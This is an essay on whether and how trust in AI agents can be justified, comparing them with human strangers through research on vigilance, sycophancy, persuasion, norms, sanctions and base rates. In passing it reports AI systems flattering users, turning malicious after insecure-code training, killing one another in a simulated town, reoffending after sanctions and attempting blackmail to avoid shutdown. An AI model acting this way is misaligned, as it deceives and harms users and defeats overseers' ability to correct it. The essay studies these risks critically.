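People don't calculate likelihood ratios when they decide whether to trust someone. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that they have a set of mental mechanisms that check what others tell them in a rougher way, which it calls "epistemic vigilance". Humans depend so heavily on what others tell them that without these checks they would be in constant danger from mistakes and lies.

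In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, the risk researcher Andrew Maynard (2026) applies the idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots and many software agents. He describes vigilance as a process that runs alongside comprehension, in which people look for reasons to doubt what they hear, using cues such as the speaker's competence, benevolence, past record and hesitations. If they find none, they provisionally accept it. Some of these sensitivities may be innate, but people learned others, such as their suspicion of advertisements.

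In the terms used above, vigilance contains a stock of rough likelihood ratios, and people acquired them from dealing with other people. Maynard thinks that language models have real characteristics to which those ratios no longer apply. He calls them "honest non-signals". They are honest because the machine does have them, and non-signals because they don't indicate what they would indicate in a person:

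- *Fluency.* People who speak clearly about a difficult subject have usually thought about it. A language model writes with the same polish when it is wrong.
- *Helpfulness.* A person who goes to trouble for you probably wishes you well. The model's developers trained it to be useful to whoever is typing.
- *Warmth.* Concern costs a person attention and exposes them to disappointment. The model can be warm to a million people at once.
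- *Apparent disinterest.* A person with nothing to gain has less reason to mislead you. The model has no visible stake, but this is because it has no interests at all, or so Maynard assumes.

Advertisers also produce signals that are easy to produce, and people have learned to ignore them. Maynard gives several reasons why this defence may fail against chatbots. Readers can't see how easily the text was generated, because a good paragraph about blood thinners looks like the work of someone who has studied them. An advertiser obviously wants your money, but there is no obvious motive behind a chatbot's answer. And an advertisement is the same for everyone, while a chatbot answers your question about your father, which from a person would be a sign of real attention.

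His explanation is that these characteristics take effort for humans and are trivial for machines. Számadó and colleagues' correction applies here, because the nurse's explanation also took little effort and was still good evidence. The problem with the machine's reply is that a bad system can produce it as easily as a good one.

The same behaviour can be weaker evidence about a machine because of how the machine was trained. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers typically collect people's judgements of its answers and adjust it to produce more of what they prefer. People prefer answers that are clear, friendly and attentive, but they often can't see whether the same system would misread an unusual letter from the clinic three weeks later. So the systems that would misread it learn to write as nicely as the ones that wouldn't. Similarly, if one tutor had coached every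 applicant for a job with the same model answers, the interview would no longer help the employer find the good applicants.

This affects manner much more than content. If the agent points out that the clinic's new letter contradicts last month's, and you check and find that it does, you have learned something about the agent's competence, because training in politeness doesn't enable a system to find contradictions. A correct and checkable answer to a hard question can be strong evidence of competence whoever gives it, though how much it tells you about the next task is a separate question.

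Language used to be a good sign of a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to Descartes, who thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. He believed a machine might utter particular words when someone touched it in a particular place, but could not hold a conversation about anything and everything. For nearly four centuries he was right about machines. Such conversation was overwhelming evidence of thought because the probability of it coming from something that didn't think was practically zero. Language models can now converse this way, so the evidence is only as strong as your reasons for believing that nothing could do so without thinking.

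Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind words without sufficient evidence, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They point out that this may happen even when people know they are talking to a program. They object that the impression is stronger than the evidence, but still accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be correct.

Maynard presents his account as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it directly. The most striking result he cites comes from a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, in which messages written by AI changed people's attitudes more than messages written by humans. He acknowledges that this result concerns short-term persuasion on particular topics and doesn't show that people had stopped being vigilant. The AI messages might have contained better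 arguments. He expects the effect to be weaker when people know the subject well, compare several sources, or repeatedly catch the machine making errors. People may also learn to distrust AI messages, as they learned to distrust advertising.

### Does the machine have a stake?

Apparent disinterest is the weakest item on Maynard's list. He writes that language models have no interests in the human sense, no hidden agendas and no stake in any particular exchange. The first claim may well be true, but the other two don't follow from it.

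First, someone else may have a stake in what the machine recommends. Maynard grants that the organisations deploying AI may have interests, but he doesn't pursue this. If the company behind your father's agent earns a commission on refills, it can set the agent up to recommend them. A pharmacist on commission might reveal it by her eagerness, or a colleague might tell you, but the agent would suggest a refill in the same tone it uses for everything else.

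Training can also bias a model's answers unintentionally. Maynard describes research by Sharma and colleagues showing that people, and the automated judges that developers train on people's preferences, sometimes rate a well-written answer that flatters a user's views above a correct one. A model trained on such preferences will tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Even if it feels no desire for your approval, its answers, much like those of a person who wants it, depend partly on something other than the truth.

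Finally, someone can give the system a goal and tell it to keep that goal secret. Maynard reasonably leaves deliberate manipulation out of his paper to limit its scope, but a chatbot's user can't rule it out. From inside the conversation, a helpful program with a hidden agenda can look identical to one without. If the program does have an agenda, its apparent disinterest is an ordinary false signal. A further worry is that a system might acquire aims of its own and behave well only while someone is watching, which would need different evidence to assess.

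"It has nothing to gain" is a poor reason to believe a machine. You would need to know who set it up, what they told it to do and what its training rewarded, and you can't learn any of that from its manner.

### What people respond to

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested how people react to these signs in an experiment based on romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone online before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. Twenty-two participants exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, for at least fifteen minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

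Participants trusted the language model more than the human partner on the study's overall measure (p = 0.007). About ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the app the model recommended, and about four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener" and reported feeling heard. The clearest differences were in emotional trust and the sense of connection. The model's lead on the reliableness scale was not statistically significant, which is roughly what you would expect if people were responding to attentiveness.

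Attentiveness takes effort for a human being, so signalling theory fits well here. A stranger who remembers your sister's exam and asks about it on Thursday has probably made an effort for you. The participants applied this ordinary human likelihood ratio to a machine, for which it was wrong, but they weren't being foolish, because the researchers had told them they were talking to people. Both the machine and the human partner had been leading up to the app all week, although the machine had seemed interested only in the participants' company.

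The study is small, though, and has serious limits. Most participants came from a university community, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out. The human partners were staff with six hours' training doing this as part of their jobs, so an experienced swindler might have done better. The two partners recommended different apps on different pretexts, which could account for some of the gap in compliance. Installing a free app also takes much less trust than handing over your savings. The experiment gives some reason to think that a machine can earn more trust than an ordinary person over a week of texting if people think it's a person. It can't establish how much more, or what happens when people know it's a machine.

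Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied people who had been told truthfully whether they would talk to a chatbot or a person. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers. The others decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won it. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, which is a large difference in this kind of research.

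Part of that rating was probably deserved. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. But in 87% of conversations it also approved, explicitly or implicitly, of what the participant was doing, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Participants noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more, but the more either kind of adviser seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was.

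Approval from an adviser that approves of nearly everything is weak evidence that your plan is good. Suppose half of all plans are good, and an adviser approves of every good one. To reach an overall approval rate of 87%, it must also approve of 74% of the bad ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, the highest possible at that approval rate. By contrast, an adviser that approves of 47% of plans could be approving only of good ones.

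Maier and colleagues also found a case where the same behaviour had different causes. When asked to advise people on how much to donate, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and human advisers suggested £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so their suggestions gave some idea of what others in that position thought fair. The researchers think the chatbot arrived at a similar figure by accommodating the user. If so, a participant who took its suggestion as a second opinion was partly getting her own opinion back.

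The advice made no statistically significant difference to what people gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed that they had, but the main results held among those who did.

People may also trust machines because they credit them with minds. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 Americans. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their own answers. They also rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states, some related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and others to experience, such as happiness and fear.

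People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. This makes sense for a quiz about populations, because memory helps with the answers and a capacity for fear doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that the result might well be different for advice about a marriage. The study is correlational, so it doesn't establish that believing a machine is intelligent makes people follow its advice.

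Participants' response to bad advice is more worrying. The answers attributed to ChatGPT came from earlier participants and were right only about 62% of the time, no better than people managed alone. When the advice contradicted them, people switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve. Their idea of what ChatGPT was like predicted their behaviour, but those who happened to get better advice were not detectably more willing to take it. The task was short and Colombatto and colleagues had not designed it to study learning, so this doesn't show that people never learn.

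People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. In the same study, those who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported trusting it more in general but were no more likely to take its advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such mismatches, in both directions, and recommends distinguishing perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust and trusting behaviour. It also stresses that people form impressions of character from very little, and that attractive faces mislead them. The human ratios were therefore never especially accurate. A system, too, can seem more or less reliable than it is.

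### The confidence trickster

Con artists have always been warm, fluent and attentive, but people still treat warmth as some evidence about a person. Why should warmth from a machine be treated differently?

The table's figure of 0.20 for untrustworthy people already includes skilled tricksters. Suppose a trickster would send the reassuring reply with probability 0.95, and other untrustworthy people with probability 0.10. Then about one in eight untrustworthy neighbours is a trickster. Your belief after reading the reply would rise only to 60% if half of them were tricksters, and would fall to 46% if all of them were, because tricksters would send this reply more often than honest people do. This is a reasonable basis for the feeling that somebody is too charming.

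People and machines therefore differ only in degree. Someone you meet on a dating site popular with swindlers may be closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left. Most neighbours belong in the left-hand column because deceiving people is hard work. A trickster has to remember his lies, can charm only a few people at a time, and may go to prison. He also has to learn to deceive well, which most careless or selfish people never do. Developers can train a model once and run as many copies as they like, so a skill that few untrustworthy people have can be standard in untrustworthy machines.

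The same behaviour can be strong evidence about a machine too, depending largely on how its developers made it. Suppose two companies sell medicine agents. The first trained its agent on customers' ratings of how caring and careful its messages sounded. The second rewarded its agent for catching errors that testers had planted in prescription letters, penalised false alarms, and ignored tone. A message from either agent saying that tonight's dose looks wrong is reason enough to ring the clinic. But the second agent's warning is better evidence of a real error, because its training did not reward it for sounding concerned when nothing was wrong. The two messages could be identical, so you would have to learn how each agent was trained from the company, or how it performs from someone who had tested it.

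## What justifies trusting a stranger, and does it extend to a machine?

Suppose your neighbour breaks her wrist the night before your flight, and a home-care firm sends a care worker you have never met. You would probably hand over the tablets even though you know nothing about her record. People routinely trust strangers in this way, such as when they eat food strangers have cooked or walk in front of strangers' cars. If that is reasonable, something must determine your initial estimate of the care worker's trustworthiness before she has done anything you could judge.

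You might reason that the care worker is human, and that you know from your own case roughly how people work. Her job has rules, which people mostly follow. She could go to prison for stealing the painkillers. Most care workers do look after people properly. You have never dealt with the software agent before either, so how much of this reasoning applies to it?

### Analogy from your own case

You know what it is like to be cold, to be ashamed of forgetting something, and to learn a routine by getting it wrong twice. You assume the care worker is similar, so you can predict that she will notice if your father is shivering, be less careful at the end of a double shift, and understand without being told that "give him his tablets" doesn't mean all of them at once.

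Reasoning from your own case is only as reliable as the similarity between you and what you're judging. A dog shares hunger, pain and probably attachment with you, so you can predict that it will guard its food, but not how it will react to a pill dispenser. A company has no hunger or shame, though its employees do. The software agent doesn't get tired, and it learned to write by predicting text, so your own case is a poor guide to when it will make mistakes.

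The philosopher Richard Foley argues that trusting your own mind commits you to some trust in other people's. You can't prove that your mind is reliable, because any proof would use the memory and reasoning you were trying to check. You trust it anyway, and Foley thinks this is rational if your way of forming beliefs survives your own careful reflection. But other people's minds work much like yours, and you got most of your beliefs from other people. Foley concludes that it would be inconsistent to trust your own opinions and give theirs no weight, so you should treat what another person believes as credible unless you have a specific reason to doubt it.

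Lizzie Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, accepts that self-trust is unavoidable but denies that it justifies trusting strangers. Ordinary human faculties make people reliable about obvious matters, such as whether there is a table in the room, but nobody needs a stranger's opinion on those. Reliability about which laptop to buy or what happened at a meeting depends on knowledge, care, or having been there, and people differ in all of these. A shared upbringing helps a little more. If your school taught you chemistry well, it probably taught your schoolmates well too, but that gives you no reason to trust a stranger who didn't go there.

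Foley could also mean that consistency requires you to treat other minds like your own, whether or not you think any of them is reliable. Fricker answers with the case of someone who escapes a predator by crossing a rotten-looking bridge because it is the only way over the ravine. That person can later refuse to cross similar bridges without being inconsistent. Likewise, you can rely on your own mind because you have no alternative, and still consistently choose not to rely on the care worker's.

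This seems right, though a weaker point of Foley's still holds. Someone who dismisses every stranger's opinion, knowing that strangers learned about the world much as she did, owes an explanation of why she is special. But the argument concerns only whether the care worker's beliefs are likely to be true, and the care worker could know what dose your father needs without caring whether he gets it.

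Foley relied on people having similar equipment and similar sources. A language model's equipment is unlike yours, but it shares many of your sources because it learned from what people wrote. If shared sources were enough, you would owe the software agent some of the trust that Foley thinks you owe a stranger. Fricker's objection still applies, however, because reading the same books as your doctor wouldn't make you able to interpret a scan.

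### The feeling of understanding people

Analogy also feels like stronger evidence than it is. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reported three experiments, each with about 400 online participants, on how well people think they understand a decision-maker. Half the participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist examining scans. The other half read about an algorithm doing one of these jobs. In both groups, some participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and others first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker reached its decision.

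| Average rating of own understanding | Human, rated at once | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated at once | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter's task | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist's task | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings for both, but much more for humans. Most participants had apparently felt they knew how a judge thinks until they had to write it down.

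The researchers looked for the cause in a further experiment with 400 people. They told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Neither message was about judges. Yet among those who heard it was easy, ratings of how well they understood a judge fell by 1.38 points once they tried to explain, compared with 0.72 for an algorithm. Among those who heard it was difficult, the falls were 0.48 for a judge and 0.91 for an algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own judgement also correlated more strongly with their ratings for a judge (0.76) than for an algorithm (0.48). Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people partly project their own thinking onto other humans. In another experiment, the fall shrank from 1.06 points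 to 0.36 when participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist.

The illusion appears to lead people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones, as Bonezzi and colleagues found in an additional experiment. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found a similar illusion about medical decisions in experiments with 2,699 participants. It made people more reluctant to use an algorithm than a human, but brief explanations of how the algorithm worked made them more willing to use one.

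People may still predict judges well, just as you can know that a friend will be late without being able to explain how she plans her mornings. But some of your confidence in the care worker may come from imagining what you would do in her place, and that isn't evidence about her. If you would never steal a patient's painkillers, you may find it hard to imagine that she would. Projection can also reduce trust. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that a man who suspects he would favour other men might expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm.

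The algorithms in these experiments scored prisoners and scans but didn't converse with people. People project more onto those who seem similar to them, so they may well project a good deal onto an agent that converses with them and asks, for example, how their father slept.

### Does training on human writing revive the analogy?

That projection might not be entirely mistaken. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a research blog post from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a chatbot is something like a character in a story. A model that learns to predict text has to predict what people in the text will do. To continue a story about a man whose friend asks him for a reference for a job they both want, it needs some representation of what the man wants and what he is hiding. It therefore learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one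 of them, which the post calls the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think it is sensible to attribute goals and beliefs to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the underlying model.

Their best evidence comes from what models learn by accident. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans. Writing insecure code has no obvious technical connection to wanting to harm people, but a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. The wider malice did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which also fits, because a programmer who writes bad code on request hasn't revealed a bad character. Another team studied a model that had developed the same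 problem and found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

Other behaviour fits less well. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. One worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's limited ability to play its character, much as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a chemist who makes the same mistake. That is plausible, but it means their theory predicts human-like intentions without human-like competence. If they are right, your own case may help you guess what the software agent is trying to do with the clinic's letter, but not whether the agent will misread the letter.

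Researchers may also count every human-like result as evidence for the theory and dismiss every strange one as a bug. Predictions made in advance would be more convincing. Researchers could choose traits that go together in people, train a model on one of them, and predict how it would behave in an unrelated task, such as whether it would report a mistake it had made with a prescription. The theory would have to predict the results better than rival theories that treat the model as a pattern-matcher or as something alien. Studies of the model's internals would also need to find that the Assistant and human characters use the same representations, while accounting for the possibility, which Marks and colleagues mention, that current methods detect shared representations more easily than new ones. Finally, the underlying model would need to have no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues leave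 this open, and if it does have aims, the Assistant's kindness may be no better evidence of them than a kind role is of an actor's own aims.

Even complete success would only show that the agent resembles *some* character. Assistants at an early stage of this later training sometimes express a wish to take over the world and make paperclips, a stock villain's plan from stories about AI. When you expected the care worker to notice that your father was shivering, you were relying on her having been cold herself, but an agent can learn human language without having human needs. Anthropic's Claude, which has no body, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

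### Norms

You can often predict what strangers will do without thinking about their inner lives. When you step onto a crossing, you trust the approaching driver to stop at the red light. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) argue in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* that if an operative norm requires someone to do something, you have a *default entitlement* to trust them to do it, meaning you may trust them without positive evidence so long as nothing counts against it. The entitlement covers only what the norm requires, so you may trust the driver to stop without evidence about her in particular, but it doesn't follow that you may trust her in general.

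The view depends on people usually following norms. They queue, and they keep infectious children home from school even when this disrupts their week. They do this partly from habit and partly because others punish offenders, even if only with a disapproving look. Simion and Willard-Kyle also cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, but responders tend to reject very unequal offers, and proposers usually offer something closer to a 60/40 split. People enforce fairness less when it becomes expensive. In one study that raised the stakes, only one of 24 responders in the highest-stakes group rejected an offer.

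Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that the entitlement to trust people is still a default, even though it depends on this evidence, because the evidence has to exist but you don't have to possess it. A child can be entitled to trust a driver without having heard of the ultimatum game. Contrary evidence removes the entitlement, including evidence you should have but don't. If people in Glasgow constantly ignore the rules about where to cross, someone who has lived there for six years should know not to trust them to follow those rules. Even a small risk of a violation matters when lives are at stake, so it is still sensible to ask the care worker for references when a blood thinner is involved.

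Simion and Willard-Kyle think that a machine's function gives it something it ought to do, which would mean that a norm can bind a software agent itself and not only its maker. But the default entitlement to trust also requires some reason to expect compliance, and the reasons they give, such as habit and fear of disapproval, are about people. We can expect a kettle to boil water because its maker would lose money by selling kettles that don't. For most machines, then, the entitlement is to trust manufacturers, and it is only as strong as the norms manufacturers actually follow. Those norms are well established for kettles, but in a new trade such as medicine agents, there may not be much established practice to rely on.

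Training can give an agent something like a habit of following rules. If the habit were dependable, you wouldn't need to care whether the agent felt bound by them. But the existence of a rule is poor evidence that an agent has the habit of following it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, describe Emergence World, a simulated town in which ten AI agents lived under a constitution that nobody enforced. Its developers started the town in the same state several times, with different models running the agents. With xAI's Grok, the town became extremely violent and all ten agents died within four days. With Google's Gemini, all ten survived, although there was serious violence. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, all ten died with little violence. One run per model is too few to establish what each model usually does, especially since Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large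 differences between runs of their own version under identical rules. Still, these results make a default entitlement to trust such agents look rash.

Software can also make a forbidden act impossible, for example by locking the agent out of the painkiller compartment. But *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that being blocked by an external mechanism doesn't show that a system recognises the prohibition. The lock therefore provides no evidence of what the agent would do with a compartment that has no lock.

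### Sanctions

If the care worker steals the painkillers, she may lose her job, her reputation and her freedom. This gives you some reason to trust her even if you doubt her goodwill, although Baier thought this kind of reason supported only reliance. The reason is also weaker than the penalties suggest, because research on deterrence finds that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, and the chance of being caught is low. In New South Wales, legal action begins within 90 days for about 21% of thefts from a person, according to figures that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite. Most people's honesty probably has other causes as well.

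Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can shame an AI agent into compliance, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way. A threat deters only those who mind the loss and can't escape it, and an AI agent might not mind the loss or might be able to escape it.

Software can easily escape a bad reputation by changing its name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that copies itself under new credentials to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the effect on reputation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent's reputation is worth £1,000 in future business. If it can never change its name, it has nothing to gain from a fraud worth less than £1,000. If it can get a new name for £10, and an unknown name is worth £300, losing the old name costs it only £710. If customers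 trusted newcomers more, so that an unknown name was worth £900, the loss would be just £110. An agent that can change its name therefore loses less by cheating when people are more willing to trust unknown agents. Xu proposes that agents stake their reputations as collateral, but also wants them to be able to create their own identities without anyone's permission, which makes the collateral easy to abandon.

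It can also be hard to find the right agent to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems. Together they break into a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives.

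On whether AI systems would mind the loss, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most systems now in use have no lasting preferences about their own future. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that agents trained on human text may respond to disapproval, but says the effect on their later conduct is unknown. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a relevant experiment in their version of the simulated town, where agents could report crimes and offenders received sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and offenders went on to target the agents who had reported them.

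That result is less general than it sounds, because all the agents ran on Grok and one of them, whose instructions prompted it to stir up conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. An agent that keeps causing trouble after being punished may just be following its instructions. The researchers also designed the rival method they were testing, which blocked crimes before they happened.

Arbel and colleagues think the law could still deter AI agents, even if the agents feel nothing. Almost any goal takes money and computing power. If agents ran legal entities that owned these resources, a fine would hinder whatever they were trying to achieve. The entity would remain as copies came and went, and its managers would have a reason to keep out agents that didn't share their goals. This does more to stop agents from escaping punishment than to make them mind it, because it works only on agents whose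 goals stay stable long enough for a future loss of resources to matter to them.

Agents like that could also be more dangerous. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Fear has the same drawback in people, since a care worker who expects to be sacked for a missed dose has a reason to hide it. However, she already has that fear, while someone would have to decide whether to build it into an AI.

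For now, any deterrence falls mainly on the company, which has money, a name and an address. Its developers can withdraw or retrain the agent after a failure. That may prevent the next wrong dose, but only by changing the agent, so it gives you no reason to think the agent was being careful before.

### Base rates

Suppose you knew that 98 of every 100 care workers from firms like this one give tablets correctly. You could start with 98% confidence that she will too, without any theory of her needs or fears. This *base rate*, the frequency of good conduct in her group, is a suitable prior probability, the starting figure that you revise with later evidence.

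Fricker's own account of trust in strangers is close to this. She thinks people learn that *certain* people are reliable on certain topics because of their training, experience or position. She can trust her doctor because she knows that the doctor went to an excellent medical school, though she didn't go there herself and couldn't diagnose anything. This kind of trust doesn't require any resemblance between them, just as people can use a lift without feeling any kinship with it. That makes base rates the easiest of these grounds to extend to machines.

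You seldom have an exact figure for how trustworthy people are either, only a rough impression from years of dealing with nurses and carers and from knowing that employers and courts remove some of the worst. The impression is useful because a new care worker has probably had much the same training and checks as the others.

It is harder to say which group the software agent belongs to. "AI agents" is too broad, given how differently the towns in Emergence World turned out. "Agents that run on the same model" may also be too broad. In the study where Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes from anywhere, every agent ran on the same model, yet one of them committed at least 86% of the crimes in each run. The most relevant group would be agents with the same model, instructions and kind of dispenser, and that group may have existed for only a few weeks.

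When someone has counted how often a person or program makes mistakes, that count deserves more weight than a feeling of understanding. A patient shouldn't choose a radiologist over a program with a better record on the same scans just because she feels she knows how a radiologist thinks. If nobody has counted, starting at 50% for the software agent only means that you don't know how reliable it is. You could ask the company how many households have used this version with this dispenser, and how many wrong doses they reported.

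## How far does a good record carry over to new tasks, situations and copies?

Last spring the neighbour gave your father his tablets for a month and made no mistakes in 60 doses. The company that provides the software agent can show you a year of correct doses in 400 other homes. Both records are good evidence of past reliability, but neither covers the two weeks you will be away.

Induction is inferring what will happen from what has happened. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of past cases guarantees the next one. In the twentieth, Nelson Goodman added that any record fits many different generalisations. Sixty correct doses fit both "she gives the right dose" and "she gives the right dose when nothing has changed since yesterday". To predict from a record, you have to assume something about which differences between cases matter.

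The choice can make a large difference. Someone who got one dose in 20 wrong would have less than a 5% chance of getting 60 in a row right, so the neighbour's error rate is probably lower than that. But suppose the clinic changed the blood thinner only four times that month, and you expect another change while you are away. If following a change is a different task from repeating yesterday's dose, only four of the 60 doses are relevant, and someone who got half of all changes wrong would still get four in a row right one time in 16.

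The right count depends on what causes her mistakes. If she makes them through inattention, all 60 doses are relevant, because her attention could have lapsed during any of them. The other 56 provide almost no evidence if she makes mistakes by misreading the clinic's letters.

### Ability

For human competence, people have a rough theory of which cases are alike. They assume that someone who can do a hard task can probably do easier ones of the same kind. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this the "Ability Model". A person has some level of ability in a field, and each task has some level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with the first and falls with the second. The model also assumes that a success is stronger evidence of ability when the task was hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of inability when the task was easy. These invented figures satisfy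 it:

| What you see | Chance if able | Chance if less able | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at an easy task | 95% | 75% | Able, by 1.3 to 1 |
| Failure at an easy task | 5% | 25% | Less able, by 5 to 1 |
| Success at a hard task | 50% | 10% | Able, by 5 to 1 |
| Failure at a hard task | 50% | 90% | Less able, by 1.8 to 1 |

Examiners use such models to grade standardised tests. If the neighbour once managed her mother's steroids, with a dose that fell every third day, you can expect her to manage two white tablets and a pink one. The model puts everyone on a single scale of ability, so it fails where people specialise. For example, a good surgeon may be bad at filling a pill dispenser. But within one field, the model works well enough that people rarely notice they are using it.

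### Character

Evidence about motives is harder to carry over to new situations. Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 paper, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued that people greatly overestimate how far someone's honesty or kindness in one situation predicts the same behavior in another. Their view is known as situationism.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that good behaviour in one situation carries over to another. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. The average correlation between a child's honesty in one kind of situation and in another was only about 0.23. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were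 late. If a few minutes' hurry matters that much, a neighbour's month of good behaviour may mainly show that she had time to spare.

Doris also used a study in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, while only one of 25 others did. A later attempt to reproduce the effect failed. The psychologist Seymour Epstein objected more generally that single acts are a noisy measure of anybody. If any two of a person's acts correlate at 0.23, the average of 20 acts will correlate at about 0.86 with the average of another 20, so a long record does predict how someone will generally behave. It predicts the next single act much less well, with a correlation of about 0.44. For a fortnight of tablets, average reliability matters most, but missing a blood thinner on one evening could matter too.

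Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda watched children at a summer camp and found that each child responded to different situations in a fairly stable pattern. One child regularly became aggressive when other children teased him but not when an adult told him off, and another did the reverse. People may therefore be consistent, but not as broadly as words like "honest" suggest. Doris accepts such narrow dispositions. But they again make it hard to tell which cases are alike, since the situations that count as similar may vary from person to person.

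Some defenders of virtue reply that genuine virtue is rare, so it is no surprise that most people in experiments don't show it. This may defend the theory of virtue, but it doesn't help you much in deciding whether to trust your neighbour, who is probably not one of the few. How she has looked after someone in a week when she was tired or in a hurry is better evidence. If anyone was checking on her at the time, though, it may not show how she acts unobserved.

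### What is easy for a machine?

Dreyfuss and Raux asked whether people also apply the Ability Model to machines, and whether they should. They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing that people found a problem easy didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

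Participants in the next experiment expected otherwise. A group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on particular problems, and a group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. On average, they thought ChatGPT would get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, compared with 85% and 30% for a person. They still relied on how hard the problems were for humans when predicting ChatGPT's performance, but about half as heavily.

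They then saw one result and revised their estimate for a different problem. Success on a hard problem raised their confidence in ChatGPT more than success on an easy one, with a difference of about 13 percentage points between the hardest and easiest problems. Failure on an easy problem lowered it more than failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection*, which means predicting a machine's performance from features that predict human performance, such as task difficulty.

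These participants may have been reasonable. Nobody had shown them how ChatGPT's results varied with difficulty, so it was natural to guess from what they knew about people. The more interesting question is whether they would drop that guess after some experience with ChatGPT.

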